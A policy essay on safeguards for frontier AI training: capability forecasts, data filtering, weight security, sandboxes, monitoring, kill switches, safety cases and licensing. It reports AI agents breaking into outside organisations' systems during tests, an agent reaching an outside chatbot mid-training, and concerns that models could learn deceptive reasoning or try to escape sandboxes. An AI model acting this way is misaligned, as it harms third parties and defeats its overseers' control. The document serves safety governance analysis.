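The company in the first example forecasts that its planned model will score 42 on the biology benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10, and its threshold is 50. If its errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model will reach the threshold is

1 − Φ((50 − 42) ÷ 10) = 1 − Φ(0.8) ≈ 21%

where Φ(0.8) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

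A manager who looks only at the central forecast would conclude that the model will be safely below the threshold and train it without stronger safeguards. A manager who wants safeguards whenever the chance of reaching the threshold is at least 20% would install them. For a given standard deviation, choosing a minimum probability like this is equivalent to adding a fixed safety margin to the forecast score.

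| Chance of crossing at which safeguards are required | Forecast score at which they are required | Does a forecast of 42 require them? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0 | No |
| 25% | 43.3 | No |
| 20% | 41.6 | Yes |
| 10% | 37.2 | Yes |
| 5% | 33.6 | Yes |

No state law sets this probability, and the Code leaves companies to choose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company that chooses the probability after seeing the forecast can get either answer by changing it from 20% to 25%, so it should choose beforehand if it wants outsiders to trust its decision.

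The chance of crossing also depends on the uncertainty the company states. With a stated standard deviation of 5, the chance falls to about 5%, and with 20 it rises to 34%. A company can therefore make its plans look safer by understating its uncertainty, without changing the central forecast. If the company's past forecasts have been 4 points too low on average, it should correct for this bias and expect 46, which also raises the chance of crossing to 34%.

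How high the probability must be to justify a safeguard depends on what the safeguard costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose filtering the training data costs $20 million and would prevent an expected $400 million of harm if the model would otherwise cross the threshold. Filtering is then worthwhile whenever the chance of crossing is above 5% (20 ÷ 400), so a 21% chance would easily justify it.

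The calculation changes if the company can add a safeguard during the run. Suppose a stronger sandbox also costs $20 million and prevents the same $400 million of harm, but the company could still avoid three-quarters of that harm by installing it halfway through, after a test gives warning. If the company waits, it risks a $20 million expense and $100 million of harm, so it should build the sandbox before training only if the chance of crossing is above about 17% (20 ÷ 120). At 21%, it should still build the sandbox first. If better evidence lowered its forecast from 42 to 40, the chance would fall to 16% and the company could reasonably wait. It should filter the data with either forecast.

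## Safeguards that operate during training

The main safeguards that operate during training are filtering dangerous material out of the training data, securing the weights and the computers that hold them, containing agents during reinforcement learning, monitoring the run, and being able to stop it. Developers do most filtering before the run, but it counts as a training-time safeguard because it limits what the model learns. Capability forecasts are rough, so developers often have to choose safeguards without knowing which ones the model will need.

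| Safeguard | When the developer must choose it | Cost of adding it late | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | Pretraining again from scratch | Nobody in the US or EU, for dangerous capabilities; China has standards on unlawful content |
| Security of weights and clusters | Years ahead for the slowest parts | Weights exposed in the meantime, and no way to recall stolen copies | The EU Code sets a minimum; American states enforce each company's own policy |
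| Containment of agents | Before reinforcement learning | Paused work, and any harm the agents have already done | OpenAI's internal rules; the EU Code in part |
| Monitoring | Before reinforcement learning, though it can expand later | Dangerous behaviour that nobody noticed | OpenAI's internal rules |
| Ability to stop the run | Before the run | Harm that continues while staff look for a way to stop it | OpenAI's internal rules; SB 1047 would have required it |

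If the company in the earlier example leaves virology papers in its data by mistake, it has to repeat 85 days of pretraining, which costs about $65 million at $1.59 per chip-hour. By comparison, a ten-day pause to rebuild a sandbox costs at most $7.6 million, which assumes every chip is idle.

In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that the security standards it introduced after the break-in at Hugging Face had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring costs money whenever a company adds it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being watched, so a run whose agents use $10 million of computing would need roughly another $2 million for monitoring.

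### Evidence on filtering hazardous data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data. Their filter searched documents for suspicious keywords, then passed the flagged ones to a classifier, a small model that sorts text. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on questions about biological threats and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats.

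The filter used less than 1% of the training compute. That share should fall as models grow, because filtering compute depends on the number of tokens, while training compute depends on tokens multiplied by parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters is 58 times larger than the one trained on the filtered data, so the same filter would use less than 0.02% of its training compute. The more serious drawback is probably that the model doesn't learn some useful biology.

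Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Filtering therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

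(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Filtering hardly changed the model's general abilities. But the unfiltered model was only slightly better than chance, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would weaken a model with expert knowledge.

Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests the effect of scale more directly. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models. They estimated that their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, would need about 7,000 times as much compute to reach the same medical ability with filtered data as with unfiltered data. This is encouraging, but the model in the earlier example was more than 200 times larger.

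All three experiments measured knowledge, mostly through test questions. Building a weapon also requires laboratory skill, equipment and planning, so a low score is only indirect evidence of safety. A filtered model can still use information supplied in a prompt, so an agent with a search engine might find and use the papers left out of its training data.

### Whether a rule should require filtering

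The case for a filtering rule is strongest for biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised, and for developers who publish their weights, because output filters can't protect a model that anyone can download.

A general rule for filtering training data would work badly for cyberattacks. A model learns to find software flaws partly from ordinary code, and removing that code would ruin its ability to program. A rule meant to keep models from automating AI research would have the same problem. A regulator would also have to define hazardous text precisely enough for companies to follow the rule, but without giving the public a guide to the most dangerous papers. If the definition were too broad, models would become less useful to people developing vaccines.

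A regulator could instead require any openly released model to withstand a set amount of retraining on dangerous material. Developers could then filter their training data, or use a better method if someone invents one. They would find out only after pretraining whether they had passed, but the risk of having to repeat a $65 million run would give them a good reason to filter beforehand. For models whose weights stay private, a lighter rule seems more reasonable, such as requiring the developer to decide before pretraining which hazardous data to remove and to record its reasons.

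### China's checks on training data

In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document, TC260-003, that sets numerical limits on what generative AI training data may contain. It instructs providers to sample each source before collecting from it, to reject the source if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or harmful, and to check again after collection.

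Providers must also assess the training data as a whole. Staff must examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. Keyword and classifier checks must cover at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the data checked must be acceptable.

The document's list of risks includes incitement to overthrow the state, promotion of terrorism, pornography, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. These limits were not designed to find text that would give a model a dangerous ability, and they would be far too loose to do so. The 300 million tokens that *Deep Ignorance* used to attack its models would be only 0.001% of a 30-trillion-token collection. If all items were of similar length, a random sample of 4,000 would contain none of that text about 96% of the time.

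GB/T 45652-2025, a national standard on the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, as "GB/T" indicates, and TC260-003 is not binding by itself either. But binding rules from 2023 require providers of public-facing services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials have used TC260-003 as a guide in that process, so a company that ignores it may be unable to launch its service.

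These rules from 2023 don't cover models that a company never offers to the public, and the state checks compliance around the time of launch. A provider still has reason to check its data months earlier, before pretraining, because a failed assessment could force it to retrain the model at considerable expense.

### Security levels at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out a common scale for the security of a model's weights. Its five levels are based on the attackers that a company should be able to stop. Level 2 covers professional hackers who take easy opportunities, level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 covers routine operations by leading states, and level 5 covers those states' highest-priority operations.

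Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 used this scale, while Anthropic had its own, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The comparison below uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025.

| Capability | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3: criminal groups and most insiders, but not states | RAND level 2 |
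| Substantial contribution to AI research | ASL-3 | RAND level 3 |
| Full automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research | At least ASL-4: states | RAND level 4 |

Anthropic asked for stronger security than Google DeepMind in the biological case, though their thresholds don't match exactly. The two companies were close on AI research, where both wanted protection against states for a model that could automate the work, presumably because a thief could use such a model to build better ones.

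Google DeepMind described its security levels as recommendations for the field, which is weaker than a promise to reach them. Anthropic's levels were requirements before it rewrote its framework in February 2026. Both companies also tied security to capabilities that they would normally confirm by testing a model, and by then it may be too late to start building level 4 protection.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies the same security standard to every model at its High threshold. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written a standard for the Critical threshold.

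### Containing, watching and stopping a run

Reinforcement learning needs more containment than pretraining because the model may run code, use tools and try many approaches to a task, including some its developer never intended. A sandbox limits what the model can reach, and barriers around the cluster limit the damage if the sandbox fails.

Monitoring catches behaviour that these barriers allow. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. Automated detectors look for warning signs and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning.

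Before reinforcement learning starts, a company has to decide whether the system that awards points can read the model's reasoning. If it can, training may teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continues to cheat. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep that reasoning away from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A company that ignored this rule might have to return to an earlier saved version of the model, because even a better monitor would be reading misleading reasoning.

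In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot during training. The monitor detected it and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that on 1 October OpenAI resumed the training it had paused after the incident, with the models cut off from the internet.

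OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room in November. Each research job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission before producing more output. Once someone decides to stop the job, the model can continue for at most 35 seconds. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), Control Room blocks all requests if it fails.

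The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to pause the job. The targets OpenAI published in August allowed 30 minutes for an alert to reach staff and another 30 minutes for them to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the job. A dangerous agent could therefore keep working for about an hour even if everyone met the targets. A company can shorten this delay by letting the monitor stop jobs automatically, but false alarms will then interrupt more jobs.

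### OpenAI's rule at the Critical threshold

The Preparedness Framework contains OpenAI's firmest written rule on whether training can continue. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It appears not to have done so by 1 September 2026, when it designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

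OpenAI could reasonably answer that it had specified the safeguards in the strict security level it required from August for work on Astra. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish a Critical standard before it resumes development, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company followed the rule or merged the halt and the new standard into one decision.

One passage in OpenAI's framework applies earlier and requires extra safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" Critical capability. If OpenAI predicted before a training run that the model would be Critical, it would need those safeguards from the first day. No other rule in the framework comes as close to imposing a duty before training based on a forecast.

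But the passage doesn't require OpenAI to make a forecast for each run, and it sets no probability at which a model counts as forecast to reach the threshold. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, but that doesn't commit it to finishing them before training.

The standard for adequate protection is vague too. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. An internal safety group assesses the evidence, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendation.

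### What a safety case for training must cover

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 would require a more explicit argument for a run's safety before it can continue, ideally a full safety case. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this run is very unlikely to harm computers outside our cluster". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. It might claim that the model can't get out of the sandbox and that a monitor would catch an escape. If the sandbox has a 1% chance of failing and the monitor misses one escape in ten, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.1%, provided the failures are independent. If the same software flaw would disable both, the chance is 1%. A reviewer should therefore check carefully for flaws that could disable both safeguards.

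A developer could also argue that its model doesn't want to escape, but this is a weak argument in the middle of training, when the model's behaviour is still changing. OpenAI accordingly relies more on sandboxes and monitoring at this stage. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on a Chinese financial news site, the safety case must cover:

- alignment training, including checks of the data and of the environments in which the model practises, so that it doesn't earn rewards by cheating
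- containment, including repeated attacks on the sandboxes and the wider research systems to find weaknesses, and records of agents' actions that nobody can alter
- monitoring that catches known kinds of bad behaviour, with a deadline for answering urgent alerts and an automatic pause if nobody does

The guidelines also call for a second staff member to write a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. This is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, under which leadership can overrule the safety group.

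After approval, auditors must have enough access to check the claims. The company must have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case. After a serious incident, it must investigate the cause and publish its conclusions.

The September incident exposes a gap in the automatic pause as 卜 describes it. The pause applies when nobody acknowledges an alert in time, but a reviewer did acknowledge the September alert. A stricter rule would pause the run unless someone had examined the alert and decided it was safe to continue.

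In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a good list of aspirations but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about relying on a list of risks, since it may omit the dangerous one. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempted escape as an incident even when the safeguards prevent it. Ten blocked attempts, for example, would be useful evidence that the sandbox works and that the model keeps trying to get out.

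Raj reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. For reinforcement learning with agents, this rule creates a duty before training, though only the company enforces it. OpenAI said in September that it was working on a framework to codify these practices. If it included the rule in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could penalise the company for breaking the rule.

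The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express, and a model in pretraining processes text without acting as an agent. OpenAI could therefore choose its data and complete pretraining without the kind of safety case required for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is also easier to assess, since the base model already exists and the company can test it.

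In late November or early December, OpenAI's leaders proposed an industry-wide rule that might apply earlier. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass a set capability threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, it would focus on whether developers could still monitor their models. OpenAI left open who would enforce the rule.

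Perplexity is closely related to the loss that developers already forecast from small models:

perplexity = *e*^*L*

where *L* is the average loss per token in natural-logarithm units. In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about 0.08, which corresponds to a perplexity about 8% lower. A company could estimate this before pretraining, so a perplexity threshold could tell it early that it needed stronger safeguards.

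Perplexity, like loss, is weak evidence of which dangerous tasks a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Combining perplexity with other evaluations, as OpenAI proposes, would help, but those evaluations can't be run without a model to test.

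## The case for binding developers before training, and the objections

Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back training for safety reasons, but either company could drop the practice tomorrow. People who want a law to bind developers before training rely on four claims:

- A model can cause serious harm before its release.
- Some protections work only if the developer chooses them before the run.
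- The developer can know enough by then to choose well.
- An outsider can check that it did.

Tests before release are not enough, because a model can cause harm before it is released. A law requiring developers to prepare before training would give the public little more than a company's promise does unless someone outside the company could check those preparations.

### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing powerful AI before release, unlike crash-testing a car before sale, can come too late, because a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a model or using it internally. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, and the model could pursue goals its developers did not intend, even during training. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the research organisation Apollo Research,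 adds that companies will deploy their most advanced future systems internally first.

In 2026 four companies confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases.

| Developer | What happened | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents in a test broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible |
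| Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic, on 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | A model broke into another company during a test by an outside firm, Irregular | Meta, which blamed a misconfiguration |
| Google | A model broke into three companies during a test in May | Google, in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal |

Anthropic disclosed another case in September, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

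The damage so far has been small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face case and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one executive's judgement. The incidents themselves support the more modest conclusion that a company can lose control of what its agents do to other people's computers while it is still testing them.

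Lawmakers could require tests before a company's staff start using a model widely, rather than before training. METR regards testing at that point as the minimum. It would deal with misuse by employees and with much of what agents might do inside the company, but it would come too late to prevent theft. METR points out that a company can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it, but that the weights can still be stolen after training stops. Tests before internal use would also miss anything an agent does during training. The case for acting earlier therefore depends mainly on the risks of theft and of agents that escape during training.

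A duty that applied before training would probably not have prevented the four cases in the table, because all of them happened during tests of existing models. A rule requiring a secure sandbox before any agent used tools, in training or in a test, would have had a better chance. Even then, someone would have had to check the barriers before the test began, because a written plan might not have helped Meta. The plan would presumably have described the model as having no internet access, and the misconfiguration would have made that false.

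The best example for binding developers before training is the OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot during a training run in September. If a law had required an automatic stop to be in place before reinforcement learning began, the agent would probably have had much less than two and a half hours before it was stopped.

### Protections that cannot wait

Data filtering and the slowest security work are the clearest examples of protections that a developer must choose early. Anthropic's delayed run suggests that vetting new algorithms is another. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that before the company uses a significant new algorithm in training, it now assesses whether the algorithm is safe and whether staff can still monitor the model. If a new method makes a model more capable but lets it reason in a form that people can't read, a company that discovers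 this after pretraining may have to choose between a model it can't monitor and another run.

Opponents can answer that this is an argument about cost, because a company can always retrain. Researchers may also find a reliable way to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which would give lawmakers much less reason to regulate the choice of data. Until then, a duty before training has the advantage of applying when precautions cost the least.

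A better objection is that security law doesn't need to mention the start of a training run. A leading developer already holds valuable weights, so a permanent duty to protect them would cover the next model too. This works as long as the next model needs the same protection as the last. If it needs more, the company has to finish improving its security by the first day of training, and a permanent duty that refers only to existing models doesn't set that deadline.

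Anthropic treated the start of pretraining as a deadline of this kind. Mathur reports that the company raised the standards it required before training its next generation of models, built highly restricted computing clusters and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The delay shows that a leading company can make these preparations before a training run, and how expensive they can be. The expense is a reason to limit a legal duty to protections that would be hard to add later.

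### Acting without a good forecast

METR wants developers to forecast what their models will be able to do and to avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle. This approach depends on accurate forecasts, and forecasts of dangerous abilities are still rough.

The *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), warns that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting could make it impossible to reduce a risk if capabilities suddenly leap. Gathering evidence through disclosure, the approach that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues favour, helps more with risks that grow slowly than with decisions a company is about to make, such as its choice of training data.

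One answer is to make the developer bear the burden of uncertainty. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless the developer shows otherwise. Their illustrative case sets a limit on the risk from a deployed system: a chance of at most one in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. If a developer had only a record of safe operation to rely on, it would need about

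3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million

years of operation without such an event to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below the limit. Developers normally rely on tests of the model instead, which they can't run before training. If a law applied this standard before training, it would in effect ban large runs.

A duty can rest on a weaker form of precaution. The law could require the same basic protections for every training run above a certain size, whatever the developer expects the model to do. These might include weight security, a tested sandbox for agents, a way to stop the run and a recorded decision about hazardous data. The developer would have to prove only that the protections are in place, not that the model will be safe. Some runs would turn out not to have needed the protections, so the burden must be small enough to justify even in those cases. This weaker form can't justify an indefinite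 delay, because the losses from a delay keep growing while the evidence for it may not improve.

The developer would still need a forecast to decide whether to do more than the minimum. But if the forecast were wrong, the basic protections would limit the damage.

### Who could check

A regulator could rely on the developer's own statement, an audit or evaluators who work inside the company, or it could require developers to get its approval. These methods differ in how much an outsider learns before the training run and in who can stop the run.

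| Method | What an outsider can learn before the run | Who can stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | What the developer chooses to write | The developer |
| Periodic audit | Mostly how the developer handled earlier runs | The developer, or a regulator that acts on the audit |
| Embedded evaluators | Plans, systems and staff opinions, if access is good | The developer, though evaluators can raise the alarm |
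| Government approval | Whatever the agency has the power and staff to examine | The agency |

Most of the existing rules depend on self-declaration, which takes little effort but lets the company select the facts. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The blogger thezvi finds these reports valuable but doubts that a law could define them in a way that a reluctant company would find hard to game.

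An auditor can compare a company's statements with its records, but serious failures may be rare and hard to find. If each of Anthropic's three break-ins had happened in a different test run, an auditor who checked 1,000 of the 141,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. A 95% chance would have required checking about 89,000 runs. Automated searches would make this easier, though the auditor would have to trust the company's logs. Audits seem better suited to checking whether a sandbox or data filter exists than to finding every time it failed.

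In his September essay, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, a team from an outside organisation such as METR with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He writes that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company does what it claims (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

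An evaluator who works in the building could check whether a developer is meeting its pre-training duties without waiting for a yearly audit. The evaluator could see the security plan while engineers are still carrying it out, try the sandbox and ask staff whether the data filter is ready.

Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. METR has also shown what outsiders can learn from a company's internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the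 training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers believed that AI helping with the work was much of the reason, and the public could not have learned how much it contributed from published benchmark scores.

According to thezvi, the companies have not given evaluators access to everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. That concern is reasonable, since someone who moves between rival companies could take valuable methods with them. But the undisclosed part of a training method may be what makes a model hard to monitor. A law could require companies to give evaluators full access and require evaluators to keep what they see strictly confidential.

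The comparison with banks also makes the current arrangement look better than it is. A bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas METR's researchers are at Anthropic because the company invited them. Evaluators who might lose their access have a reason to soften their criticism. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and a legal right of access would help evaluators at Anthropic too.

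Even well-informed evaluators may be unable to prevent harm. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Congressman Ted Lieu told Amodei that access for outsiders would have "limited effect if you can’t control your models", and asked him to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off. Lieu is right that observing a run is different from controlling it, but an evaluator could test that certification by asking the company to stop a run and timing how long it takes.

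### Permission to train

Government approval is the strictest requirement, because an official could refuse it. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues discussed requiring a licence before a company widely deploys a frontier model, or earlier, before the company develops it. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that applying it to the models of that time could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

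Anthropic has moved towards this position. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block or deter the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warned against heavy-handed regulation. By November, Amodei wanted the power to cover training as well. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training, and that regulators could block training inside the company if they judged the risks unacceptable.

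This sounds more like a veto, which lets a company start unless an official objects, than a licence, which makes it wait for approval. WPXI quotes Amodei as describing "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety. A model can reach a threshold only once it exists, so the power may mostly serve to stop runs already in progress. Combined with the risk assessment before training, it could still let a regulator act on a plan that looked reckless.

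The choice between a licence and a veto matters most when the regulator is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up.

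Training reviews would have the same problem. Suppose five developers each start four large runs a year, and each review occupies one team for six weeks. The 20 reviews would take 120 team-weeks, and two teams could finish only 17 of them in a year. The other three runs would start without a review under a veto, but would have to wait under a licence. Leaving 20,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $10.7 million at the price in the earlier example, almost certainly more than a third review team. The institute also suggests that with only about five leading developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch.

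An official who approves a training run would be approving a plan, because there is no model to examine yet. The official can judge whether the weights will be secure and whether the company has set conditions for stopping, but not whether the model will be dangerous. Buhl and colleagues note that critics say safety cases provide false assurance, because adequate ones are hard to write and review. A permit could give the public the same false assurance. It would be more honest to issue the permit for stated protections and require the developer to return after the first tests.

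Some politicians find all of this too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), and Congressman Ro Khanna wants to ban AI that improves itself. A ban would avoid the risk that officials approve a dangerous training run. But someone would still have to decide which planned models would be too powerful, so a ban would depend on forecasts even more than a duty to install safeguards would.

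### Research, compute and rules on use

Researchers also learn what a method can do by training models, and a permit requirement would let an official block such an experiment for political reasons or because the work is unfamiliar. At the price and speed in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $90 million, so hardly any university project would need permission. But researchers at the largest companies would still need it, and a later government could lower the threshold.

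METR replies that society already expects strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results. This analogy is a better argument for securing model weights than for requiring a permit. A laboratory usually knows that its pathogen is dangerous, while a developer is often trying to find out whether its model is. Fixed conditions that any developer can meet would restrict research less than a permit that depends on an official's discretion.

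Opponents are also right that compute is a poor measure of danger. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations in two years using only 1.1 × 10²⁵, well below the American threshold. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that a law should cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds so that it applies to very large developers. Capabilities are a more direct measure of danger, but nobody can test them before training. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of a model's danger, and according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them the burden of compliance.

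Laws still use compute thresholds mainly because developers can estimate compute early and outsiders can check it. A compute threshold will sometimes cover a harmless model and miss a small, dangerous one. These errors are tolerable if the early duties are modest and other rules cover smaller models once tests show they are dangerous.

Rules can also become outdated quickly. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, while a mature understanding of the risks could take decades. He would rather companies try rough commitments and keep revising them. Amodei's change of mind gives this argument some support. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of today's. A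 pause then might have used up political goodwill for little benefit.

But a developer that is free to revise a commitment can also drop it, as Anthropic did with its general promise to pause. A statute could fix the duty and leave the method open. According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases spread through other industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that detailed design rules did not encourage companies to assess their systems thoroughly. A law could similarly require a developer to justify its security and its choice of data before pretraining, without naming a particular filter or type of encryption. Such a requirement would be vague, and a regulator would need enough expertise to recognise a bad justification.

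The remaining alternative is to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. A hospital or a bank knows far more than a developer about how it will use a model, and regulators already understand hospitals and banks. For discrimination in lending or bad medical advice, this approach seems better than anything a government could demand before training. Courts could also make companies pay for the harm they cause. In a passage thezvi quotes with approval, Amodei wants to keep that liability but denies that it is enough to ensure safety. A developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and compensation comes after the harm.

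Rules on use work badly against a thief, who has already decided to break the law. They also fit the Hugging Face break-in poorly, because nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. A legislature could treat the company's own test as a use of the model and require a secure sandbox for it. The company would then have to finish the sandbox before the test began, or before the training run if the rule also covered agents in training.
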